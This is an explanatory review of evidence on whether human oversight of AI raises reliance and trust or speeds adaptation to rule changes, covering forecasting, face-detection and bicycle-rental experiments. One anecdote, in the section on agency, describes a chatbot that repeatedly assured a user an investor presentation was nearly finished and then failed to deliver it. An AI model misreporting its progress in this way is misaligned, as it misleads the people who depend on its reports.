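# Does human involvement make AI systems more trusted and more adaptable? The claims and the evidence

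## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Human involvement in artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers and policy writers often call "human in the loop", means that a person changes a system's output, gives it feedback, reviews its decisions or writes the rules it follows. For example, a doctor may check an AI reading of a retinal scan before acting on it, or a loan officer may have the power to reject a computed refusal. The usual reasons for involving people are safety and accountability, but two other arguments are common. One is that people rely more on systems they understand and can influence. The other is that human oversight lets a system follow political and regulatory change, while a fixed model (one whose learned parameters do not change after release) cannot do so until developers update those parameters by retraining it on new data.

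Nobody can test either argument as it stands, because each covers several different people and outcomes. Four narrower predictions come closer to something a researcher could check:

- Influence raises reliance. People follow or use a system more when they can alter its output or its settings.
- Understanding raises reliance. People follow a system more when it is transparent, that is, when they can see how it reaches its outputs, through a model simple enough to read or through an explanation.
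- A human reviewer reassures the people whom a decision affects, such as loan applicants, who never touch the system themselves.
- Human oversight speeds adaptation to a rule change, meaning a change in law, policy or instruction that alters the correct answer for the same facts.

These can occur separately. A forecaster may be free to adjust a number from a model she does not understand at all, and an applicant may be reassured by a reviewer who approves everything.

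### Where the claims come from

Companies and trade publications mostly present the claims as settled. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, lists adaptability and greater trust among the advantages of human-in-the-loop systems. The computer maker Dell tells business customers that the approach "builds critical trust among users and stakeholders". On adaptability, LegitScript, a compliance company, argues that human oversight keeps decisions in line with policy as regulations and enforcement priorities shift. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights supports a similar view with the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG and let Lehman Brothers collapse on judgement, without a model to follow. The example shows people deciding under novel conditions, but it includes no comparison with what a revised model or a different procedure would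 have done. The engineering institution IET does credit researchers, on its blog, with the finding that users trust robotic AI more when they can adjust its output.

Academic and policy papers give more careful reasons than the companies do, but not always more careful evidence. The overview article *Trust, Regulation, and Human-in-the-Loop AI* argues that human involvement builds trust because it improves performance and safety, and because people, unlike many deep learning systems, can explain their decisions in ordinary language. It does not test whether trust rises as a result. It also adds a caveat that the companies omit: oversight is unlikely to repair public distrust if the public sees it as coming from experts at the top. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, write that oversight helps to maintain trust and to keep systems in line with regulation. They support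 this with three worked scenarios, on bank loans, student performance and patient scheduling, which show how to match the level of oversight to the level of risk but do not measure any effects.

The European Commission's ethics guidelines make human agency and oversight one of seven requirements that a system should meet to be "deemed trustworthy". This sets a standard for the system and does not predict whether people will trust it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is narrower. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the Act's rule on human oversight, states that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not state that oversight will raise trust or speed up adaptation.

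In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) interprets the overall purpose of the Commission's original proposal for the law as creating citizens' trust, on the reasoning that people who trust a technology will use it and so gain its benefits. He cites a test, a 2021 study by Aoki, for the claim that people initially trust a system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. He adds that if that human's oversight does not work, the trust is misplaced and may harm the people who hold it.

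### Trust and reliance

Laux's warning only makes sense if trust and its justification are separate. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve their goals in situations where the person is uncertain and could be harmed. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the system, using it, or delegating a task to it. Algorithm aversion, a much-studied form of low reliance, is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it err.

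*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge. In the study, 56 people from the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science and engineering students, each watched seven short videos of everyday actions, for a total of 392 trials. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI system's. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

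Participants rated their trust at 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials. In 172 of those high-trust trials, or 79.3%, they still kept control, 146 times by choosing to check and 26 times by rejecting the help. Even at the highest rating, 37 of 64 choices were to check. But participants did delegate more when their trust was higher. They chose full delegation in 45 of the 217 high-trust trials and in only 3 of the other 175, and when a person's trust rose one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Willingness to delegate also rose gradually from one task to the next, which trust did not explain, as trust ratings showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether learning, growing comfort or fatigue caused the rise.

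The 79.3% probably overstates how much checking people would do at work. The choice was hypothetical, so people could say they would check without having to do it. The middle option also covered everything from a glance at one scene to answering the question again from scratch. A trust score is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do, which was not done in this study either.

Reliance also doesn't show whether relying was a good idea. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) calls this ideal calibrated reliance. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a system gets 90 cases in 100 right and a person alone gets 70. Someone who accepts every recommendation makes 90 correct decisions, 20 more than they would alone,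 but overrelies ten times. People can therefore overrely and still get better results overall, which is one reason arguments about overreliance stay unresolved when nobody says whether they mean the number of wrong recommendations accepted or overall accuracy.

Measuring appropriate reliance takes some care. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that several common measures miss it. The share of decisions in which a person agrees with the AI, for instance, counts agreement with good and bad advice alike. Final accuracy is not enough either, since a person who already had the right answer and then saw the AI confirm it has shown no judgement about the AI. A stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, records the person's own answer before the advice appears and looks only at the cases where one party is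 right and the other wrong:

- Relative AI reliance = (person starts wrong, AI is right, person switches) ÷ (person starts wrong, AI is right)
- Relative self-reliance = (person starts right, AI is wrong, person holds firm) ÷ (person starts right, AI is wrong)

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. If an intervention such as a human reviewer or an explanation makes people better at judging when to rely on the AI, it should raise one score without lowering the other.

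### Who is involved

"Human involvement" also leaves open which human is involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual classification, which is by position. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This classification is useful for designing a workflow, but less useful than sorting by who acts when judging the claims about trust. A planner correcting her own sales forecast and an official ruling on a stranger's loan are both "in the loop", yet the trust at stake is the planner's own in the first case and the applicant's in the second.

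| Who acts | What the person does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the system | Changes an output before it takes effect | That one output |
| A user of the system | Gives feedback, such as marking a message that a spam filter caught by mistake | Later outputs, but only if the system learns from the feedback or developers act on it |
| An official or other professional | Reviews a decision about somebody else and confirms or replaces it | That one decision |
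| The people who write the rules | Set the policies and instructions that the system must follow | Every later decision under those rules |

Adjustability means that users can change a system's outputs. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces a recommendation with a different decision. Laux distinguishes reviewers who can change a decision while it is being made from those who correct it afterwards, for example by going through system logs.

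Evidence about one row does not carry over to the next. Finding that forecasters use a model more when they can adjust its numbers would not show that loan applicants feel better about having an official review decisions. Human involvement can also exist in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manager who is formally responsible for a system but can neither understand nor change it.

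### Four grades of evidence about trust

The weakest evidence is what people say they want. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the software company Salesforce that asked what would increase people's trust in AI. Respondents could pick several answers, and they most often chose transparency (42%), followed by human validation of outputs (35%) and greater user control (32%). Such figures show demand for a feature, but they cannot show that it would change anyone's behaviour.

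Imagined scenarios give stronger evidence, because researchers can vary one detail at a time and compare groups. Zysk and colleagues asked 181 people to play a team leader rating three fictional job applications, first alone and then again after a recommendation from an invented AI system. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first rating. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.06 with no added control, 0.30 when participants could set the system's priorities, 0.25 when the advice came from a colleague using the system, and 0.33 when an experienced colleague had supposedly verified it. Only verification by an experienced colleague differed significantly from no added control under the study's corrected statistical threshold.

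The result suggests that people rely more on advice that somebody has checked. But the system was fictional, the priorities participants set had no effect on the recommendations, and no real applicant gained or lost a job. The weight of advice also rises just as much when people follow bad advice.

Experiments that pay participants more for correct answers remove part of this weakness. Because the researcher knows which answers are correct, the study can show both how much people rely on a system and whether they rely on it at the right moments. Random assignment then lets the researcher attribute a difference to the control or the explanation. But such experiments cannot show how professionals behave after months with a real system. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 simulated the AI.

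Field studies observe real users with real stakes, often for longer than experiments do, so they deserve the most weight on questions about behaviour at work. But organisations rarely assign reviewers at random, so a good experiment can be better evidence of cause than a field study without a comparison group. The correct answer in the field is also often unknown. When a caseworker overrides a recommendation, for example, nobody may ever learn whether the override was right.

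The order also depends on the prediction. Asking people is a good way to learn whether a human reviewer reassures applicants, because reassurance is an attitude, but they need a concrete decision to consider. Finding out whether the reassurance is warranted requires data on the reviewer's performance.

### What to measure when the rules change

None of these methods settles the adaptability claim unless a rule changes during the study. The relevant outcomes are then how long decisions take to comply with the new rule, how many errors are made in the meantime, and whether any previously correct behaviour is lost.

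Suppose a benefits agency raises its income limit on 1 March. Ten of the 200 applications it handles each day fall between the old limit and the new one, and its model keeps refusing all ten. Over 30 days that makes 300 wrong refusals. If reviewers catch six of the ten each day, they prevent 180 of these and 120 remain, but the model still refuses all ten on day 30. A study that counted only the remaining errors would show that the reviewers helped the system adapt, while one that tested only the model would show no effect from them.

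The evidence depends on what human review is compared with, as well as on what is measured. The agency could retrain the system, or it could update it without retraining by changing its instructions, the documents it retrieves or a separate layer of rules. Review can also lead to retraining. In appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide to the AI Act's requirements, an overseer who notices that performance is getting worse can start the retraining. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise includes a question about whether public bodies watch for outside changes that should trigger a new policy or a new implementation. Noticing a change is necessary, but it gives little indication of how long the correction takes.

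Human involvement may even lengthen the wait. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in finance, starts from the view that static policy specifications are brittle when regulation changes. It would accept an update only with evidence, the owner's approval, regression checks (tests that what worked before still works) and a plan for undoing the change. The checks protect behaviour that was already correct, such as the agency's refusal of applicants whom an unrelated rule excludes. But they also take time, and the old limit stays in force while the owner deliberates, causing ten wrong refusals a day.

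## Do people rely more on a system they can influence?

The claim that people rely more on a system they can influence comes mainly from forecasting experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In 2015 they found that most people would let an algorithm forecast for them if they knew nothing about its record. People who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also watched the algorithm beat the human. Even the best forecasting models make mistakes, so anyone who reacts this way will reject nearly every model whose record they know. People might avoid a model because they cannot step in when they think it has gone wrong, so *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting them step in would be enough to win them back.

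### The forecasting experiments

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school seniors to predict the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A percentile gives a student's rank on a scale of 100. The researchers also told participants about a statistical model that used the same nine facts. Analysts had built the model from the records of thousands of students, and its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

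Forecasters earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles of error, and anyone whose average error was more than 25 got nothing. A forecaster who matched the model's usual accuracy would therefore have earned $2.

In three of the four groups, participants had to commit themselves before they started, either to the model or to their own judgement. The groups differed in what they could do with the model if they chose it:

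- One group could not change its forecasts at all.
- One group could move each forecast up or down by as much as 10 percentiles.
- One group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked.

People who chose to use their own judgement never saw the model's forecasts. The remaining group was not offered this choice and saw the model's forecast for each student before entering whatever forecast they wanted.

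Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% did so when they could overrule ten forecasts. Both groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more than the group that could not. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more people using the model, since those who relied on their own judgement were much more likely to make very large errors. In the group with no choice to make, final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average. The difference was 18.66 among people who forecast without seeing the model, so seeing its forecast before forming a view probably moved people's own forecasts closer to it.

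The preprint of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* has four main studies, while the journal article has three. In the extra study, 1,040 online workers estimated how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They could use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The main text of the journal article omits this experiment, apart from a reference to a supplementary study that repeated the result with a different forecasting task. Both versions give the same figures for the two experiments on student scores in which people chose at the outset.

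| Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it | Accuracy compared with the group that could not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts, by any amount) | Better under both rules |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 online workers | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of 20 forecasts, by any amount) | Slightly better with the 5-rank limit, though chance could explain it; no gain with ten free changes |
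| Student scores, 816 online workers | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Better under all three limits |

In the airline experiment, people who could freely replace ten forecasts chose the model far more often than people who could not change it, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who chose it moved the ten forecasts they could change by an average of 4.17 ranks, compared with 1.83 ranks in the group with a 5-rank limit. The minority who turned the model down despite this freedom also forecast unusually badly, perhaps because careless people were more likely to turn it down. A further experiment in the preprint's supplement had the same outcome. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that limiting the size of people's changes may work better than limiting how many they make.

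### How little control is enough

Dietvorst and colleagues used the online experiment on student scores to test how much freedom people need. When changes were limited to 10 percentiles, 71% of people chose the model, as did 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Differences that small could easily be chance. The researchers had expected that fewer people might choose the model as the limit got tighter.

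This is odd if people want control in order to correct the model. Someone who moved every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction would only have cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus was the same for any average error between 15 and 20, so this person would not have earned more. People also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. The average change was 5.00 percentiles with a limit of 10, 2.61 with a limit of 5 and 1.33 with a limit of 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about having more of it.

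A small allowance attracts about as many users as a large one and leaves them less room to spoil good forecasts, which is convenient for designers. But people's willingness to use a system is therefore poor evidence that they have real control over it. Someone could presumably sell a bad system by adding a control that changes almost nothing. The experiments didn't test this, because the model was better than most of the people using it, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that the effect may shrink with much less accurate models. The experiments also tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a limit of 1 might have put people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more of them.

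The share of people who choose a model also overstates how much they rely on it. Dietvorst and colleagues define use as the weight a person gives to the algorithm's forecast, and one measure of that weight is how far the person's final forecasts are from the model's. Among people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose the model, against 47% of those who could not change them. But the first group then moved away from the model, and their final forecasts were not significantly closer to it than the second group's. Only the groups limited to adjustments of 5 or 2 percentiles ended up clearly closer. All three groups still made smaller errors than the group that could not adjust the forecasts, so the adjustments didn't cancel the benefit to accuracy.

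### After people have seen the model's mistakes

In the earlier experiments, participants chose a method before using the model or seeing how well it did on their students. In the last of the main experiments, 818 online workers first made ten forecasts with a method the researchers assigned. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. The workers then learned their average error and earnings, and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

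People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, about equally so with and without a limit on adjustments, but they were not significantly more confident that it had performed well. In the second round, more than 80% of every group used the model in some form, even though they had seen it make errors. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to give up that control and use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had no say. This comparison slightly favours adjustability, because those who had no say made no forecasts of their own and so received no feedback on how well they would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led these participants to overrate their own judgement.

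Free adjustment made the forecasts worse. In the first round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts as much as they liked made significantly larger errors than people who had to use them unchanged. In the second round, the average error was 17.90 percentiles for people who adjusted within the limit, 18.20 for those who left the model's forecasts alone, 20.25 for those who adjusted freely and 24.50 for those who used only their own judgement. People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers decided which kind of adjustment each person was offered, and people offered limited adjustment did better overall than people offered free adjustment. Forecasters with information the model lacks might gain from more freedom, and these experiments can't settle whether human changes improve decisions in general.

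None of the participants was a professional forecaster working on familiar material, and Dietvorst and colleagues say that studying professionals would be especially informative.

### Control over building the model

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated part of this work and added process control, which gives people a say in how the model is trained. They tested two forms of it, choosing the training algorithm and changing the input factors the model learns from. They use "outcome control" to mean a say in how a prediction is used in the decision, as when a forecaster adjusts it.

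They only partly confirmed the effect of outcome control. Choosing the training algorithm made people less averse to the model, but changing the inputs did not. People with both outcome and process control were no less averse than people with only one. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier workshop paper on the same work, concludes that involving users does not always increase reliance. They had recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and they discuss how hard it is to replicate such crowdsourced studies. That difficulty also matters for the original finding, since three of the four experiments in the preprint used Mechanical Turk workers.

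No single rule easily fits all these results. Combining two kinds of control brought no extra benefit, which fits the idea that people want some influence but are indifferent to more. That idea doesn't explain why choosing a model's inputs had no effect, since deciding what a model learns from is arguably a bigger influence than moving its forecast by 2 percentiles. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that adjusting a prediction makes people feel that the final decision is theirs. Choosing inputs may be too far removed from the decision to create that feeling, but the same should then be true of choosing a training algorithm.

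### Is it about algorithms at all?

People may dislike handing over a decision to anyone or anything, not just to an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, half of whom could use an algorithm's forecasts and half an earlier participant's. Everyone was told that the forecasts they could use were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use them from 21% to 41% for the other person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable.

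Other experiments support this reading. According to Irlenbusch, Ivanova-Stenzel argued in 2025 that what looks like algorithm aversion may be reluctance to give up decision authority. Her participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found in 2024 that performance feedback made people rely more on AI but rarely removed their wish for personal control. If people still want control after learning that it costs them money, better information about a system can persuade them to use it only to a limited extent.

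People who will be blamed for an error have good reason to want the final say. Allen and Choudhury, whose 2022 study Irlenbusch also describes, found more algorithm aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. People might also hold on to a decision because they are overconfident. Dargnies and colleagues found in 2026 that managers often failed to delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own skill as recruiters, and that managers delegated more after feedback on their mistakes.

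But people don't always want to keep control. In two experiments by Hüholt and Szech (2026) on moral choices with real consequences for donations, participants delegated more often to an AI than to another human, apparently because this let them shift the responsibility. Chevrier and colleagues found in 2024 that delegation depended mainly on what people expected to earn from it. Reliance can also increase for reasons other than control. Greiner and colleagues reported in 2026 that people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. Under fixed pay, describing the algorithm as "human-augmented" increased its use, so a very slight human contribution had an effect, as it did with the 2-percentile limit.

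According to Irlenbusch's summary, Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that robo-advice, meaning automated recommendations on how to invest, works best when investors remain free to follow or ignore it, because this freedom keeps them engaged. The investors have a veto, which differs from the power to adjust a number, and the proposed reason for the benefit differs too. Engaged investors may reject some recommendations, so the advice can work better without people following more of it.

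A related question is whether people need control over a system's output to keep using it after it fails. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Users who felt that AI increased what they could do in their lives often kept using it after serious errors. One business owner continued even after a chatbot repeatedly assured her that an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, leaving her to make it herself. A medical student who had received a false figure when asking for investment advice told the researchers: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

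His remark is a good example of reliance without trust, but the study provides little evidence about adjustability. Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean a person's sense of being able to act in the world, which they distinguish from a feeling of control over the technology. They also recruited only people who already used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad mistake.

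### When influence means correcting mistakes

In the forecasting experiments, people changed an output that affected their own pay. Users can also influence a system by giving feedback on its mistakes, but in one experiment this lowered trust.

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 photographs. The researchers had placed boxes on the photographs by hand, to control the errors, but told participants that an AI system had drawn them to mark human faces. For every participant, 18 of the 90 images contained errors. Some participants only said whether each image was right or wrong. The others also corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made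 them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

The system learned nothing, but the researchers varied its apparent accuracy over the three rounds. It rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round. At the end they rated their agreement with three statements: that the system was reliable, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow.

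Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether or not it improved. They had expected trust to rise if the system improved after the corrections and fall if it did not. For each measure, chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments (p < 0.01). Making corrections had a modest effect on trust, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust scores. Trust was lower even though people noticed when the system got better. Those who saw it improve were also more convinced that it was using their corrections than those who saw no change.

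However, the people who corrected errors both did extra work and believed that the system was learning from it, so either could have caused the difference between the two groups. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They used the same face-detection task, kept accuracy at 80% throughout, and added two groups. One corrected errors without expecting the system to learn, and the other only flagged errors but believed that it would learn. The four groups had 107 participants in total.

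Honeycutt and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2026 paper that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in a task with objectively correct answers, but their results for this experiment are weaker. Trust scores did not differ significantly between people who corrected errors and people who only flagged them. For estimated accuracy, they report F(1,103) = 3.71 with p = 0.050 and treat the result as not significant. That F value corresponds to a p of about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The only significant difference was that people who made corrections gave a more negative answer than people who did not when asked how the system had changed over the three rounds, although it had not changed.

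The abstract also states that the effect appeared whether or not the system improved. Only the 2020 experiment can support this, because accuracy was constant in all the 2026 experiments. The later face-detection experiment is not an independent replication, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups. It also averaged fewer than 30 people per group, so it could have missed a real effect. The best evidence that correcting errors lowers trust is therefore still a single experiment from 2020, and the effect on trust did not reappear in an enlarged version of that experiment.

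Two further experiments in the 2026 paper used a different task, in which participants read short textbook passages that a system had classified as history or computer science, along with the five words that had most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected wrong classifications, and a third corrected classifications and edited the list of influential words. The researchers told the two feedback groups that the system was learning from them, which again was untrue. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 computing students.

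The system was right 80% of the time throughout each experiment, but all groups in the face-detection experiment thought it became less accurate over time, and all groups in the text experiments thought it became more accurate.

### Why might correcting mistakes lower trust?

Honeycutt and colleagues have offered several explanations for the lower trust, some better supported by the data than others. In 2020 they suggested that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. A person who disagrees with the system has to redraw a box before moving on to the next image, and so spends more time and attention on the errors. This would explain why trust was lower even when the system improved, and it is consistent with the later finding that believing the system would learn made no significant difference. But nobody asked participants how many errors they remembered, and Honeycutt and colleagues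 acknowledge that annoyance at the extra work would produce the same pattern.

Research on how people react to having a say in decisions suggests that they may instead lose trust because the system ignores their feedback. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza found in 1995 that members of decision-making teams trusted a leader more when the leader actively considered their input. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found something similar in 1996 for procedures that gave people a say. Honeycutt and colleagues summarise the two studies as showing that giving input reduced trust when it was ignored. The same may be true of software. In a 2008 study by Stumpf and colleagues, users wanted to give feedback, but if it led to no meaningful change, they became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any.

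The face-detection results count against the idea that being ignored lowered people's trust, but they don't rule it out. People who saw the system improve did not trust it more than people who saw it decline, and people who expected it to learn did not react differently from people who didn't, as this explanation would predict. However, no system in these experiments ever used anyone's corrections, so nobody could see a mistake disappear because they had fixed it. Participants who had been led to expect updates also believed only weakly that the system was learning, giving an average of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

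The title of the 2026 paper offers an explanation based on the difference between fact and taste. On this explanation, people who give feedback on questions with a right answer are correcting a faulty system's mistakes, while on matters of opinion they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. Some research on recommendations fits this explanation. Parra and Brusilovsky found in 2015 that people who could adjust the weights in a system for recommending academic papers judged the same recommendations to be more relevant.

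The new experiments only weakly support this theory. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. The two tasks also differed in their material, in the work that corrections required, and in whether participants saw reasons for the system's decisions. One result from the text experiments is particularly hard to explain with this theory. Participants who corrected the system's labeling of passages as history or computer science, which had a definite right answer, did not trust the system significantly less than people who gave no feedback. Changing a label takes less effort than redrawing a box, so effort or memory explains this result more easily than the difference between fact and taste.

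The theory doesn't explain the forecasting experiments either. A student's percentile on a maths test is as much a fact as the position of a face in a photograph, yet Honeycutt and colleagues place those experiments among the more subjective cases. A more obvious difference is that forecasters couldn't see which predictions were wrong when they adjusted them, whereas people in the face-detection task could easily see that a box around a tree was a mistake. Forecasters could also leave any prediction as it was, while people in the face-detection task had to correct every error they saw. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest further research on voluntary feedback, because many real systems make it optional. They measured only attitudes and impressions, so it remains unknown whether the people who trusted the face detector less would have stopped using it.

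## Do people rely more on a system they understand?

Participants in the forecasting experiments knew which facts the model used and how large its average error was, but not how it turned those facts into a forecast. If people avoid a model because its workings are a mystery, explaining it might win them over as well as a little control does, and nobody would have to change a number. People who make this argument often call for "transparency" without saying which of three kinds of information they mean:

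- How a model works in general. A lender might publish the weight its model gives to income, debts and missed payments. Researchers call this global interpretability.
- Why a model gave one particular answer. A refused applicant might learn that two missed payments counted most against her, which is local interpretability.
- How often a model is right. A loan officer might see the model's error rate, or find out later which of the approved customers repaid.

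Only information about how often the model is right directly addresses accuracy, since someone could understand every weight in a bad model. Irlenbusch adds another kind of transparency, telling people that AI is involved, but this doesn't tell them whether they should rely on its output. He describes a 2024 study by Leib and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty about equally often whether or not they knew it came from AI.

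### Transparency and control in one experiment

Bohlen and colleagues varied transparency and adjustability together in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 online participants used the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 an hour and averaged 190. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy, and all learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

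The model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of humidity + … + effect of time of day

Each effect can follow a curve. For example, rentals might rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. The model adds the effects together, so a graph of each one lets a reader see how the model works. About half the participants saw these graphs, and the others got no information about the model's logic.

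The three levels of control followed the design of Dietvorst and colleagues. Two groups chose at the outset whether to use the model. If they used it, one group had to accept its predictions unchanged, and the other could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Anyone who declined the model never saw its predictions. The third group saw every prediction and could enter any number. This group did not choose whether to use the model, so the evidence on that choice comes from the other 180 of the 280 participants.

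People were significantly more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions (p = 0.003). Of the 88 people who could adjust them, 65 chose the model (73.9%), compared with 47 of the 92 who could not (51.1%). Transparency had no significant effect (p = 0.72). Of the 97 people who saw the graphs, 62 chose the model (63.9%), compared with 50 of the 83 who did not see them (60.2%).

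The shares for transparency combine people who could adjust the predictions with people who could not, so they don't isolate the effect of the graphs on people who had no control. Bohlen and colleagues had thought an explanation might matter most for that group.

The average errors, in bicycles, were as follows:

| What participants could do | Saw the graphs | Did not see the graphs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
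| Could not change the predictions | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Could adjust each one by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Could adjust freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |
| All participants | 108.8 | 115.9 | 112.3 |

Adjustability reduced errors significantly, while the reduction from transparency could be chance (p = 0.09). Neither effect noticeably depended on the other, so the graphs didn't replace control or clearly help people use it better. Errors were low with free adjustment partly because, by design, everyone in that group saw the model's predictions. On average, every group would have done better by copying the model, but 68 individuals beat it, 67 of whom had access to its predictions.

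### What a sample of 280 could have missed

The graphs raised the share of people choosing the model by 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that transparency has no effect. With groups of this size, an experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so the graphs could have led one more person in ten to choose the model without the experiment showing it.

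The same uncertainty affects the comparison between transparency and control. Adjustability raised the share choosing the model by 23 points, 19 more than the graphs did, but by a rough calculation the confidence interval for that 19-point difference just includes zero. The experiment gives good evidence that adjustability makes people more likely to choose the model, but weaker evidence that it does so more than transparency.

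The errors are also consistent with a small benefit from the graphs. People who saw the graphs made smaller errors at every level of control, by 6 to 15 bicycles. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect this small in their main analysis.

They also tested quite a weak form of transparency. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and nobody measured how closely participants studied the graphs. The graphs described the model in general, so a participant predicting rentals for a wet weekday morning had to work out which parts mattered. Most people also know without a graph that rain discourages cycling. Explanations might matter more if they appeared beside each prediction, or in medicine, where fewer users could guess how a model makes its predictions.

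### Earlier experiments with explanations

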